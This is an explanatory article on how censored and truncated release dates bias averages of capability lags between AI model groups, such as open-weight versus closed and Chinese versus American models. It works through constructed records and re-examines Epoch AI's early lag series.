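# Censored dates in AI capability records, and how to read and report average lags

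## What a capability lag is, and what it means for a date to be missing

A capability lag is the time between the day one group of AI models first reaches a given score and the day a second group does. The leader is the group that usually reaches scores first, and the follower is the other group. Most published comparisons are between closed models, which people can use only through a company's own service, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. Others are between American and Chinese models.

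Analysts average these lags mainly to forecast. If open-weight models have usually run some months behind closed ones, then an ability that appears in a closed model today should appear in an open-weight model roughly that many months later. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) fits trend lines to both countries' records to forecast when Chinese models will match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Average lags also matter for policy. They give a rough measure of how much time a ban on chip sales might gain, and they suggest how long a government has to prepare before open-weight releases make a dangerous ability widely available. All these uses need dates for both groups, and most records are missing some of them.

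### From scores to a lag

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that matched o1-preview at several score levels on multiple benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The releases were 130 days apart, so the lag at those levels is about 4.3 months.

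That figure comes from *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks. It measures lags at a series of score thresholds, which on most of the benchmarks are 5%, 10%, 15% and so on. The lag at each threshold is the time from when the first closed model (the leader) crosses it to when the first open model (the follower) does. A lag is closed once the follower has crossed the threshold, and open while only the leader has. A strong new model can cross several thresholds on the same day, so the analysis counts each pair of models only once per benchmark.

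The lag depends only on when each group first reaches a threshold, so each group's history can be reduced to its record series, which plots the best score it has reached so far against time. This line jumps when a release sets a new record and otherwise stays flat. A threshold is a horizontal line across the chart, and the lag is the length of that line between the leader's record series and the follower's. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures back from an open-weight model's release date to the first day a public proprietary model had matched or beaten its score. For DeepSeek-R1 he also finds a lag of 130 days, using a different measure of capability.

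Because progress comes in jumps, a small change of threshold can change the lag. By scaling01's estimate, Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, scored between two successive American record holders, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. The lag is correctly given as 5.29 months if the threshold is GPT-5.3-Codex's score, or as 4.37 months if the threshold is Kimi K3's own score, which GPT-5.4 Pro was the first American model to reach.

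Lags can be grouped by year using either the leader's date or the follower's. The 4.3-month lag between o1-preview and R1 counts towards 2024 when grouped by the leader's date (the forward-looking lag) and towards 2025 when grouped by the follower's date (the backward-looking lag). *How far behind are open models?* uses the follower's date because open models have not yet matched the newest closed models, so the length of those lags is still unknown.

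### Months and points

The gap between two record series can also be measured in points, by subtracting the follower's best score from the leader's on a given day. This measure doesn't use crossing dates, so missing dates don't affect it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports both a four-month lag and an 8-point gap on its own capability scale for open-weight models in early 2026.

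Points do not convert into months at a fixed rate. Epoch AI found that the top score on that scale has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A gap of 7 points is six months of progress at the faster rate and fourteen months at the slower one. If the leader speeds up and the follower repeats its path six months later, the gap in points widens while the lag stays the same. Anyone who wants to know when a capability will arrive therefore needs the lag, even though some of the dates used to measure it are missing.

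Measuring lags over several years also requires a common scale, because a single benchmark is useful for only a limited time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0% on a hard test, while a good model and an extremely good one both score 100% on an easy test. A benchmark separates models only while their scores are in the middle of its range, and Epoch AI puts the usual time before saturation at one to three years.

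The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into one scale, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It rests on item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central equation:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. When C equals D, the model's expected score is 50%. The slope sets how fast the expected score rises with capability. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning code. Because some models have taken several of the tests, the benchmarks can be compared with each other, and a statistical fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. Epoch AI then sets the scale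 by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so only differences between models' scores are meaningful.

Because the ECI comes from a joint fit, new results can shift the scores of old models even when the old models' own data have not changed, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. This can change the date of a first crossing. In one Epoch AI table, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, has 153.99 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released on 11 December, has 152.03. In a later table they have 153.45 and 153.72, so the leader's first crossing of 153.5 moves 23 days later, to 11 December. Each score also has an uncertainty of several points, so a crossing date on the ECI is an estimate even when the release date is exact.

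Comparisons of open and closed models use two indices from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, but only its Progress Index is suited to dating first crossings. The other, the Intelligence Index, is a weighted average of current tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine evaluations in version 5.0.1, with a quarter of the weight each on knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The firm replaces tests as models master them, and scores then drop. VentureBeat reported that top models went from 73 to 50 or below with version 4.0. A series of records that spanned such a change would be meaningless. The Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* uses for comparisons over time, is an item response theory estimate like the ECI. Raschka chose it because its scale is meant to stay consistent for models released years apart.

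### What a release date can show

All the crossing dates so far are release dates. A laboratory has a model before the public does, so the release date is only an upper bound on the day the laboratory first had the ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is dated 7 April 2026, but scaling01 notes that Anthropic's employees had access to a version of the model six weeks earlier, from 24 February, though it may not have been the same version. The difference may be larger for OpenAI's o3. Epoch AI lists a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025. If the December model already had the later score, a lag counted from the release is almost four months too short.

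Release dates understate the lag in ability when the leader holds its models back for longer than the follower does, and overstate it when the follower holds back for longer. Epoch AI suspects that its own open-weight estimate is somewhat low because the leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models. Outsiders seldom know either delay, so a published lag is best read as a lag between public releases, whose dates are on record.

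Patchy testing makes crossing dates too late in much the same way. If nobody tested the first model to cross a threshold, the recorded date is that of a later model. *How far behind are open models?* used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, to judge at each threshold whether the recorded models could plausibly have been first, and overruled some of its rejections. It excluded thresholds where a major untested model would probably have changed the lag substantially.

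### Censored dates

Statisticians call a date censored when they know only the range it falls in. A crossing is left-censored if it happened before the record begins, and right-censored if it has not happened by the record's last day. ECI scores start in January 2023, so the leader date is left-censored for any level that American models had already reached by then.

The o3 model is an example of the second kind. When Epoch AI compared the two countries, no Chinese model had yet passed o3's score. The data included models from as late as 17 December 2025, eight months after o3's release, so the lag at that threshold was at least eight months. In a later Epoch AI table, Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from 27 January 2026, scores 148.2 points and o3 scores 147.3, so the lag was at most 9.4 months.

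Together, the two tables place the follower's crossing between two known dates, which makes it interval-censored. Interval-censoring also arises whenever a source gives only the month. If the record for o1-preview and R1 gave only "September 2024" and "January 2025", the lag could be anything from 93 to 152 days. Epidemiologists routinely face the same problem when they measure the delay from first symptoms to a confirmed diagnosis. *Estimation of the Actual Incidence of Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19) in Emergent Hotspots* treats both dates as intervals one day wide. A day makes little difference to a lag of several months, but a missing start or end of the record can make a large difference.

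Let B be the first day of the record and E the last, and let L and F be the days the leader and the follower cross a threshold. The lag is F − L. The examples in the table assume the record runs from 1 January 2023 to 31 December 2025.

| Leader's date | Follower's date | What follows for the lag | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | Exactly F − L | Leader 1 March 2024, follower 1 September 2024: 6 months |
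| Known | Unknown: not crossed by E | At least E − L | Leader 1 July 2025, follower still short: at least 6 months |
| Unknown: crossed before B | Known | At least F − B | Leader before 2023, follower 1 January 2024: at least 12 months |
| Unknown: crossed before B | Unknown | At least E − B if the follower has still not crossed by E; nothing if it too crossed before B | Follower still short: at least 36 months. Both before 2023: no information |

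The third row is easier to misread than the second. In the second row, the leader has crossed and the follower has not, so the lag is clearly still growing. In the third, the follower has caught up and the data include the exact date of its crossing, but the leader crossed at an unknown date before the record began. Because L is earlier than B, F − L must be greater than F − B. A missing leader date at the start of a record therefore gives a lower bound on the lag, just as a missing follower date does at the end.

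The mistake is easy to make in a spreadsheet. If an analyst enters the first day of the record as the leader's date, the spreadsheet shows a lag of 12 months for the third example, without marking it as a minimum. The true lag might be 13 months or 30. If both groups crossed before the record began, the analyst can't calculate even a minimum, because the crossings could be a week or three years apart.

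Upper bounds on the lag are also possible when the two groups' records begin on different days. Suppose testers know exactly when the leader crossed the threshold, but first test the follower's models a year later and find them already above it. The follower crossed sometime before that test, so the lag is at most a year.

### Cases that never enter the data

Truncation differs from censoring in that the whole case is missing from the data, not just part of its date, and the data don't show how many cases are missing. A hospital study that ends in June will include a patient who fell ill in late May only if they were admitted quickly. Slower cases from the same week are left out, so the recorded delays near the end of the study are too short on average. *Time between Symptom Onset, Hospitalisation and Recovery or Death*, a study of Belgian COVID-19 patients, had to allow for this. *Best practices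 for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* lists censoring and right truncation as separate biases, and reports that estimates of delays have rarely dealt with either correctly.

Truncation also occurs in capability records. A model needs at least four usable benchmark scores to receive an ECI value, so a model with fewer cannot set an ECI record, however good it is. Analysts can also turn censored lags into truncated ones by leaving them out of an average. The charts in *How far behind are open models?* show thresholds that only closed models have reached as dashed arrows marked "open pending", and each arrow gives a lower bound on a censored lag. The trend curves in the same analysis use only lags that have ended, so a reader who has the curves without the charts cannot tell how many lags were still running or how long they had lasted.

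## How missing dates move an average: the derivation and a constructed record

When a lag is missing a date, analysts usually leave it out of the average or fill in the first or last day of the record. Either choice normally makes the average too short, and by more in some years than in others, so a constant lag can seem to grow or shrink.

### Why long lags go missing first

As before, B and E are the first and last days of the record, and L and F are the days on which the leader and the follower cross a threshold. If L is missing because it falls before B, we know only that the lag is at least F − B. If F is missing because it falls after E, we know only that the lag is at least E − L. The true lag is longer by B − L in the first case and by F − E in the second.

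The start and end of the record also determine which lags have both dates. For thresholds that the follower crossed on 1 October 2023, in a record that begins on 1 January 2023, the leader's date is present if the lag is nine months or less and missing if it is longer. An analyst who leaves out the undated lags therefore removes all of these lags that are longer than nine months. The same happens at the other end. If the leader crosses a threshold nine months before E, the follower's date is in the record only if the lag is nine months or less. *Challenges in control of Covid-19* (2020) describes the same problem in data on hospital admissions.

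The chance that a record contains both dates of a lag falls linearly as the lag gets longer. Kivelä and Porter (2014), in *Estimating inter-event time distributions from finite observation periods in communication networks*, derive this for the gaps between events such as one person's successive e-mails. If events are spread evenly over a record T months long, a gap of τ months that begins inside the record has a chance of (T − τ)/T of also ending inside it. In a four-year record, the chance is 87.5% for a lag of 6 months, 62.5% for 18 months, 25% for 36 months and zero for more than four years.

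This is enough to work out how far the average falls short. Suppose that the true lags have mean μ and variance σ² (the average squared distance from the mean), that none is longer than T, and that the mix of lags stays the same over time. Each lag then counts towards the observed average in proportion to T − τ:

observed mean = average of τ(T − τ) ÷ average of (T − τ)

The average of τ² is μ² + σ², so the top line equals Tμ − μ² − σ². The bottom line equals T − μ. Dividing one by the other gives

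observed mean = μ − σ² / (T − μ)

The error depends on how much the lags vary. If they were all equal, leaving out the undated ones would shrink the sample but would not move the mean. The error is largest when the lags are very uneven and the record is short.

One of Kivelä and Porter's data sets, which covers about 300,000 e-mails sent over 83 days, allows a check on this formula. The mean gap between a person's e-mails is 0.91 days counting only the gaps that lie wholly inside the record, and 1.51 days after a correction for the gaps that the record cuts off. With the corrected mean and variance, the formula predicts an observed mean of 0.96 days, close to the actual 0.91.

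A very short record may contain almost no complete gaps to average. *State estimation for temporal point processes* (2015) simulated events that came 0.05 time units apart on average. The shortest observation period consisted of two windows of 0.0625 units each. Fewer than half of the samples for that period contained a complete gap between events, and the gaps that did fit were much too short on average.

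### Filling in the missing date

Substituting B or E for a missing date keeps every lag in the average but records the lower bound as if it were the lag itself, so the average must still be too short.

Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, simulate waiting times for 1,000 patients. They stop observing each patient at a random moment, which hides the true waiting time of about 31% of them. When they leave out these patients, the median drops from its true value of 25 to 22.06.

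They print the first ten simulated patients, so readers can work out both shortcuts by hand. For four of the ten, observation ended before the wait did. The true waiting times of those four average 34.0, compared with 24.8 for the other six, because longer waits are more likely to be cut off.

| Treatment of the four hidden waiting times | Mean of the sample |
|---|---|
| True times used for all ten patients | 28.5 |
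| Four patients left out | 24.8 |
| Observation time entered as if it were the full waiting time | 22.6 |

Substitution does worse here than leaving out the four censored patients, even though it uses all ten patients. Two of the four were observed for only about 6 time units, and those two values pull the mean down sharply.

Chemists have the reverse problem with concentrations too low to measure. *Analyzing lognormal data* explains that deleting these values makes the average too high, and so does replacing them with the lowest concentration the instrument can detect. With lags, the values that cannot be measured are the long ones, so both shortcuts make the average too low. *Administrative Censoring in Ecological Analyses of Autism and a Bayesian Solution* also objects to substitution because the analyst treats invented values as real observations, and the stated uncertainty does not account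 for what is unknown. The paper adds that the harm can be negligible if few values are affected and the detection limit is low compared with most measurements. At the start of a capability record, though, most values may be affected.

### The first-year ceiling

A lag with both dates in the record cannot be longer than the time from B to F. If the follower crosses during the first year, then

F − L ≤ F − B ≤ 12 months

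A lag that closes in the first year cannot be measured as longer than 12 months, however long it really is. This limit rises by one month every month, reaching 24 months at the end of the second year and 36 at the end of the third. A chart of measured lags by follower date therefore has an empty triangle in its upper left corner, where no point can appear.

The maximum yearly average is even lower when an analyst substitutes B for the unknown leader dates. Each value is then at most F − B, which ranges from zero for a follower crossing on the first day of the year to 12 months for one on the last. If the follower's crossings are spread evenly over the year, the average value is at most about six months.

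Suppose that every lag is exactly 12 months. An analyst who leaves out undated lags will notice that there is nothing to report for 2023. If the analyst instead substitutes January 2023 for the unknown leader dates, a follower crossing in January gets a lag of 0 months, one crossing in February gets 1 month, and so on up to 11 months in December. The average for 2023 is then 5.5 months. From January 2024 on, all the leader dates are known and the average is 12 months, so the lag appears to have more than doubled.

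A similar rise occurs at the start of an epidemic. Champredon and Dushoff (2015), in *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission*, modelled an outbreak in which the underlying time from one person's infection to the next person's averaged 8.3 days throughout. When they grouped these intervals by the date of the later infection, the mean began at 0 and rose to well above 8.3 days. The early intervals in that model really were short because the outbreak had just begun, whereas the early lags in a capability record only look short because the leader was already crossing thresholds before the record began.

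Grouping by leader date puts the ceiling at the end of the record instead. A threshold that the leader crosses in the last 12 months of the record can be closed only if its lag is under 12 months.

### A record in which the true lag is always 12 months

These effects are easier to see in an invented record where the right answer is known. Suppose the leader crosses two new thresholds every month and has done so for years. The follower matches one of them after 6 months and the other after 18. The two thresholds must belong to different benchmarks, because on a single benchmark the follower could not pass a higher score before a lower one. The average lag is (6 + 18) / 2 = 12 months in every year, whichever date we use to group the lags.

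The data run from January 2023 to December 2026, and each crossing is dated to the month. The analyst uses only lags with both dates in the record. With complete data, each year would have twelve lags of 6 months and twelve of 18 months.

| Year | By follower date: 6-month lags | By follower date: 18-month lags | By follower date: mean | By leader date: 6-month lags | By leader date: 18-month lags | By leader date: mean |
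|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2024 | 12 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2025 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 10 |
| 2026 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| All years | 42 | 30 | 11 | 42 | 30 | 11 |

Grouped by follower date, 2023 should have 24 lags, but only six have both dates in the record. The twelve 18-month lags that closed in 2023 all began in 2021 or 2022, before the record starts, so none of them counts. The 6-month lags that closed between January and June 2023 also began before the record, between July and December 2022. That leaves the six 6-month lags that closed from July on, with a mean of 6 months.

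In 2024 all twelve 6-month lags have both dates. The 18-month lags that closed from January to June began in 2022, and only the six that closed from July to December have a known leader date. The mean is (12 × 6 + 6 × 18) / 18 = 10. In 2025 and 2026 no dates are missing and the mean is 12. A reader of the chart would see the follower fall further behind, from 6 months to 10 to 12, although nothing about the follower has changed.

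When lags are grouped by leader date, the early years are complete, because a lag that began before January 2023 falls outside the record whether it is long or short. The later years are missing lags that have not yet closed. Of the 18-month lags that began in 2025, the six that began from January to June closed by December 2026, and the other six are still open. The mean of the closed lags for 2025 is 10 months. For 2026, only the 6-month lags that began from January to June have closed, so the mean is 6 months. This drop makes the follower appear to be catching up.

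Both charts use the same 72 lags. One shows the lag doubling and the other shows it halving.

The mean of all 72 lags is 11 months, one month below the true mean of 12, so the missing dates distort the overall average much less than the trend. The formula gives the same result. Each lag differs from the true mean by 6 months, so the variance is 36, and 12 − 36 / (48 − 12) = 11. The mean would be 10.5 months for a three-year record and 9 months for a two-year record.

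Yearly averages also make the error look more gradual than it is. The monthly mean by follower date is 6 from July 2023 to June 2024, then jumps to 12 in July 2024, when the first 18-month lag with a known leader date closes. The 2024 mean of 10 averages across this jump, and no single month that year has that mean.

Substituting a date for each unknown one gives different numbers but the same false widening. Suppose the analyst keeps all the closed lags, enters January 2023 for every unknown leader date, and groups the lags by follower date.

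| Year | Lags with both dates, total months | Lags given a substitute leader date, total months | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6 lags: 36 | 6 lags entered as 0 to 5 months: 15; 12 lags entered as 0 to 11 months: 66 | 117 / 24 = 4.9 |
| 2024 | 18 lags: 180 | 6 lags entered as 12 to 17 months: 87 | 267 / 24 = 11.1 |
| 2025 | 24 lags: 288 | None | 12 |
| 2026 | 24 lags: 288 | None | 12 |

The 2023 figure is now even further from the true value than when the analyst left out the undated lags, but the 2024 figure is closer. In 2023, 18 of the 24 values are substitutes. An 18-month lag that closed in January 2023 enters the average as zero. The mean over all four years is 10 months, compared with 11 without the undated lags.

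If an analyst enters December 2026 for each missing follower date at the late end and groups by leader date, the yearly means are 12, 12, 11.1 and 4.9, the same figures in reverse order.

The two false trends behave differently as the record gets longer. With another year of data, and undated lags left out, the means by follower date for 2023 to 2027 are 6, 10, 12, 12 and 12. The false widening stays in the same years unless someone extends the record backwards by testing older models. By leader date, the means are 12, 12, 12, 10 and 6. The mean for 2025 has risen from 10 to 12 and the mean for 2026 from 6 to 10, while 2027 starts at 6. An analyst who updated this chart every year would report each time that the lag had recently begun to shrink.

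### Which years to distrust

Let D be the longest plausible lag, and let the record run from B to E. If the follower crosses a threshold at B + D or later, the leader's crossing must also be in the record, because it came at most D earlier. As far as missing dates are concerned, we can therefore trust averages grouped by follower date from B + D on, but not earlier ones. If the leader crosses a threshold at E − D or earlier, the follower has had time to match it before the record ends. We can therefore trust averages grouped by leader date up to E − D, but not later ones.

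In the constructed record, D is 18 months. Averages by follower date are incomplete before July 2024, which affects the figures for 2023 and 2024. Averages by leader date are incomplete after June 2025, which affects the figures for 2025 and 2026. Only these four figures in the table differ from 12.

Epidemiologists use both halves of this rule. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* (2023) covers the delay between a patient's first symptoms and the hospital's report. It warns that if the data contain only patients who fell ill on or after the first day of the record, delays grouped by report date should be estimated only for report dates more than the maximum delay after that day. It sets the maximum at 56 days for its Swiss COVID-19 data, which covers 97% of the delays. *Real-Time Estimation of COVID-19 Infections* (2021) states that, for patients grouped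 by the date they fell ill, missing reports cause no problem if that date is more than the maximum delay before the end of the data.

D is hard to choose because it can't be estimated reliably from the suspect years. If the longest lag measured in the first year is 11 months, that may only be because of the ceiling. Epoch AI's comparison of the United States and China gives a range of 4 to 14 months since 2023. The 14-month gap runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed it. The record was 16 months old at the start of May 2024, so nobody could have measured a much longer gap by then. For a record like this one, 14 months is therefore the smallest sensible value of D, and a cautious analyst would also try a larger one.

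The choice of D considerably changes how much of the record is reliable. For data from January 2023 to December 2026, a D of 14 months makes follower-date averages suspect until the end of February 2024 and leader-date averages suspect from November 2025. With a D of 24 months, follower-date averages are suspect until the end of 2024 and leader-date averages from January 2025, so each grouping has only two reliable years.

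The distortion can be ignored if the record is long enough. Kivelä and Porter's rule of thumb is that it stays below 1% if the record is more than 100 times as long as the longest gap seen in it. A four-year capability record is only about three and a half times as long as a 14-month lag.

The rule also helps in choosing how to group lags. *How far behind are open models?* groups them by follower date and argues that its current gap can be compared fairly with earlier ones. The derivation supports this grouping for recent years. But the comparison with earlier years is fair only if those years come at least D after the benchmark's record starts, and each of the 17 benchmarks has its own starting date.

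*Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* recommends the opposite grouping, by the first event, with a correction for cases still open at the end of the record. Without the correction, grouping by first event produces the false narrowing in the table. Grouping this way avoids the distortion at the start of the record, but *Inferring time-varying generation time, serial interval, and incubation period distributions for COVID-19* points out that it excludes cases that began before observation did, which can leave few cases and make the early estimates noisy. The section "How to report a lag when dates are missing" describes estimators that can recover the true mean.

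When the record is long enough, missing dates affect neither grouping between B + D and E − D, so the two can be checked against each other there. In the constructed record, this period runs from July 2024 to June 2025, and both groupings give an average lag of 12 months. If the averages differ in such a period, the cause must be something other than missing dates.

### When the error goes the other way

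Substituting B or E can only shorten an average. Leaving lags out shortens it when there are many lags spread evenly over time, but can lengthen it when there are few. Suppose the follower matches two thresholds in 2023, one in February after a lag of 3 months and one in December after a lag of 11. The true mean is 7 months. The leader crossed the first threshold in November 2022, so the analyst leaves that lag out and the mean for 2023 becomes 11 months. Among lags that close on the same day, the longest always go missing first. But a short lag that closes early in the year can go missing while a longer one that closes later stays in the average.

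Missing models can instead make lags look too long, because an untested follower model can make the recorded crossing too late. If this makes every follower crossing in the constructed record three months late, the lags of 6 and 18 months become 9 and 21. With undated lags left out, the means by follower date are then 9 months for 2023, 11.4 for 2024 and 15 for each of the two later years. The means for the later years are three months too long, while the missing leader dates still make the 2023 mean too short. The 2024 mean, which comes from twelve lags of 9 months and three of 21, is nearly right because the two errors almost cancel.

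Coverage can be very thin. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many subjects, the data behind *How far behind are open models?* had almost no Chinese open models. The analysts added five by hand from public and self-reported scores, and all the open-model crossings on that benchmark come from those five. When leader models are missing, the leader's recorded date is too late and the lag looks too short, which is the opposite of the effect of missing follower models.

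The same analysis gives two more reasons why measured lags may be too long. First, people who run private benchmarks often use outside companies to host open models, and hosting faults can lower the scores, making the follower seem to cross a threshold later than it should have. Second, the first model recorded above a threshold is often one that had a lucky result. If a benchmark tests more closed models than open ones, the closed group has more chances of an early lucky crossing.

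A real change in the lag can make the two groupings differ even when every date is known. Suppose the follower takes 6 months to match everything the leader reaches up to December 2024, and 18 months for everything after that. By leader date, the average jumps from 6 months in 2024 to 18 in 2025. By follower date, it is still 6 in 2025, because the leader had reached everything the follower matches that year in the second half of 2024. The first 18-month lag closes in July 2026. Both series are correct, but they date the change differently. An analyst who wants to know when the follower began to fall further behind should use the leader-date series once the lags have closed.

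The groupings can also give different average lags when the lags themselves stay the same but the leader speeds up. Park, Sun and colleagues (2020) show why in *Forward-looking serial intervals correctly link epidemic growth to reproduction numbers*. Each delay has the same length in both groupings, but the groupings put different delays together. When first events are becoming more frequent, a larger share of today's second events follow recent first events, so grouping by second event gives a shorter average delay. If first events grow exponentially at rate r, grouping by second event multiplies the weight of a delay of length τ by e^(−rτ), which shrinks as the delay gets longer.

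If thresholds are a fixed number of points apart, the leader has begun to cross them more often. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, growth in the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index accelerated by 90% in April 2024. Suppose that in the constructed record the leader goes from crossing two thresholds a month to four in April 2024, and the follower still matches half of them after 6 months and half after 18. From October 2024 to September 2025, two 6-month lags close every month but only one 18-month lag does. The mean by follower date is then (6 + 6 + 18) / 3 = 10 months, even though no date is missing and no lag has changed. In October 2025 the additional 18-month lags begin to close and the mean returns to 12. If the number of crossings kept doubling every year, the follower-date mean would stay at 10 and the leader-date mean at 12.

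## Published lag series at their early end

Epoch AI publishes the scores and method behind its comparison of American and Chinese models, so readers can check its earliest lags. The average lag since 2023 is seven months, within the range of 4 to 14 months mentioned earlier. For lags that closed before May 2024, the leader's date is uncertain by several months.

### How the series begins

Epoch AI calculates a lag for every day. It takes the score of the best Chinese model on that day and works out how long ago the best American model was last at or below that score. Scores within one ECI point of each other count as equal. Until a new Chinese record arrives, the lag grows by one day every day. The seven-month figure is the mean of these daily lags, so a long wait between Chinese records has a large effect on it.

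According to the method note, ECI data begin in January 2023. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that data on earlier models are too sparse. The method note also reports that Epoch AI dropped the first record holder from each country, Meta's LLaMA-65B and the Chinese model Baichuan1-7B, because neither was likely to have been at the true frontier.

Dropping LLaMA-65B was sensible, since it led the American record in February 2023 only because no 2022 model had a score. But the American record now starts with GPT-4, which came out on 14 March 2023 and has 125.76 points. No Chinese model in the table came within a point of that until DeepSeek-V2 on 7 May 2024. Before then, the series has no American model at or below the Chinese score, so the rule gives no starting date for the lag. An analyst can leave those days out or count from GPT-4's release, but the method note doesn't specify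 which Epoch AI did.

If the analyst counts from GPT-4, the lag between 6 September 2023 and 6 May 2024 is just the number of days since GPT-4 came out. It is 176 days on 6 September, when Baichuan2-13B set a Chinese record, 292 days on 31 December, and 419 days on 6 May. Qwen-14B and Yi-34B raised the Chinese record by 17 points during this period, but neither shortened the lag. In 2023 the lag cannot exceed 9.6 months, which is even lower than the usual first-year ceiling.

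The 14-month maximum has a firmer basis because both dates are known, but it depends on counting DeepSeek-V2 as tied with GPT-4. DeepSeek-V2 has 125.54 points, slightly fewer than GPT-4. Without the one-point tolerance, the first Chinese model in the table to pass GPT-4 is Qwen2.5-72B, from 19 September 2024, and the lag is 18.2 months. Epoch AI also treats DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with GPT-4 in its separate comparison of open and closed models, because the difference isn't statistically significant. That is reasonable. The maximum could also be too long, because Qwen1.5-72B, which came out on 4 February 2024, has no score. If it had already matched GPT-4, the lag would be 10.7 months.

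### The lags of 2023, recalculated

The lags in the table below are recalculated from one version of the US–China scores; Epoch AI did not publish them. The table lists each Chinese record from September 2023 to the end of 2024, except Baichuan1-7B. The fourth column measures the lag from the first American model still in the series that came within a point of the Chinese score or beat it. The last column measures it from 30 November 2022, when OpenAI launched GPT-3.5 to the public in ChatGPT.

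| Chinese record | Release date | ECI | Lag from first American model in the series | Lag if GPT-3.5 had reached the level at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-13B | 6 September 2023 | 100.18 | 5.8 months (GPT-4) | At least 9.2 months |
| Qwen-14B | 28 September 2023 | 111.82 | 6.5 months (GPT-4) | At least 9.9 months |
| Yi-34B | 2 November 2023 | 117.26 | 7.7 months (GPT-4) | At least 11.1 months |
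| DeepSeek-V2 | 7 May 2024 | 125.54 | 13.8 months (GPT-4) | Does not apply |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19 September 2024 | 129.26 | 4.2 months (GPT-4o) | Does not apply |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | 136.51 | 3.4 months (o1-mini) | Does not apply |

These figures don't reproduce the published series exactly. In this version of the table, DeepSeek-R1 came out 34 days after o1, the first American model to reach R1's score, but the published minimum lag is four months. Epoch AI must have used different scores or a slightly different rule for its headline figures.

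GPT-3.5 is hard to place because its score and its launch date belong to different versions. The table lists it with a publication date of 30 November 2022 and a score of 116.62 points, but the versions with this score date from June 2023 to January 2024, when GPT-4 was already ahead. If GPT-3.5 is dated by those versions, it never held the American record and so does not enter the lag series. The table also lists text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model from 28 November 2022, without a score.

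The longer lag is more likely for Qwen-14B. The launch version of GPT-3.5 would have to be almost six points weaker than the later versions to fall more than a point short of Qwen-14B. A change that large is possible. Epoch AI gives the May 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro 126.16 points and the September version 132.22 in the scores behind its open–closed comparison. But later versions are not always better. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 is about four points below the March version.

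Yi-34B scores 0.64 points more than GPT-3.5, which is within the tolerance, so the two count as equal. If we treat this tie as Epoch AI treated the one between DeepSeek-V2 and GPT-4, the lag runs from GPT-3.5's launch and is at least 11.1 months. If Yi-34B was clearly better than GPT-3.5, the lag runs from GPT-4's launch and is 7.7 months.

The scores are too uncertain to settle the question. The uncertainty intervals are 108 to 122 points for Yi-34B and 106 to 122 for GPT-3.5, both about 15 times as wide as the tolerance. The interval for GPT-5.1, from November 2025, is less than four points wide. GPT-3.5's score can also change by more than the tolerance when the data change. Its November 2023 version has 119.63 points in Epoch AI's open–closed table, three more than in the US–China table, while the scores of Claude 2 and the June version of GPT-4 differ by less than a point between the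 two tables.

Even the longer lags are lower bounds, because GPT-3.5 may not have been the first American model to reach these levels. An earlier model in the same family, text-davinci-002, dates from 15 March 2022 and has no score either. If it had already reached Qwen-14B's level, the lag would be 18.5 months.

### What a 2023 average can and cannot show

Counted from GPT-4, the three lags that closed in 2023 average 202 days, or 6.6 months. This is a lower bound because GPT-4 had appeared by 14 March 2023 with a score well above those of all three Chinese models, and an earlier American model could only make the lags longer.

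The bound assumes that the three Chinese models were the first Chinese models to reach their levels. Several Chinese models from 2023 have no score, including InternLM-20B, which came out about ten days before Qwen-14B. If InternLM-20B had already reached Qwen-14B's level, the lag from GPT-4 would shrink from 6.5 months to 6.2. Such gaps are expected because Epoch AI tests frontier models first and covers smaller ones less fully, as its staff explained in a discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

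A 2023 average can't show whether Chinese models' lag was growing or shrinking, because the answer depends on one unscored model. The three lags that closed in 2024 average 218 days, or 7.2 months. If we count the 2023 lags from GPT-4, the average rose slightly, from 6.6 months to 7.2. If we count them from GPT-3.5, it fell from at least 10.1 months to 7.2. The 2024 average also depends heavily on one lag of nearly 14 months, since the other two are about four months each.

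The seven-month average for the whole series is much less sensitive. Suppose Epoch AI did count the early days from GPT-4. The days from 6 September 2023 to 6 May 2024 then make up 29% of the series, if it runs to the date of the newest model in the table, 17 December 2025. Counting from GPT-3.5's launch instead adds 104 days to the lag on each affected day. This raises the overall mean by about a week if only the days before Yi-34B's release are affected, and by about a month if all the early days are. If Epoch AI left the early days out, the mean doesn't change, but it describes only the period since May 2024.

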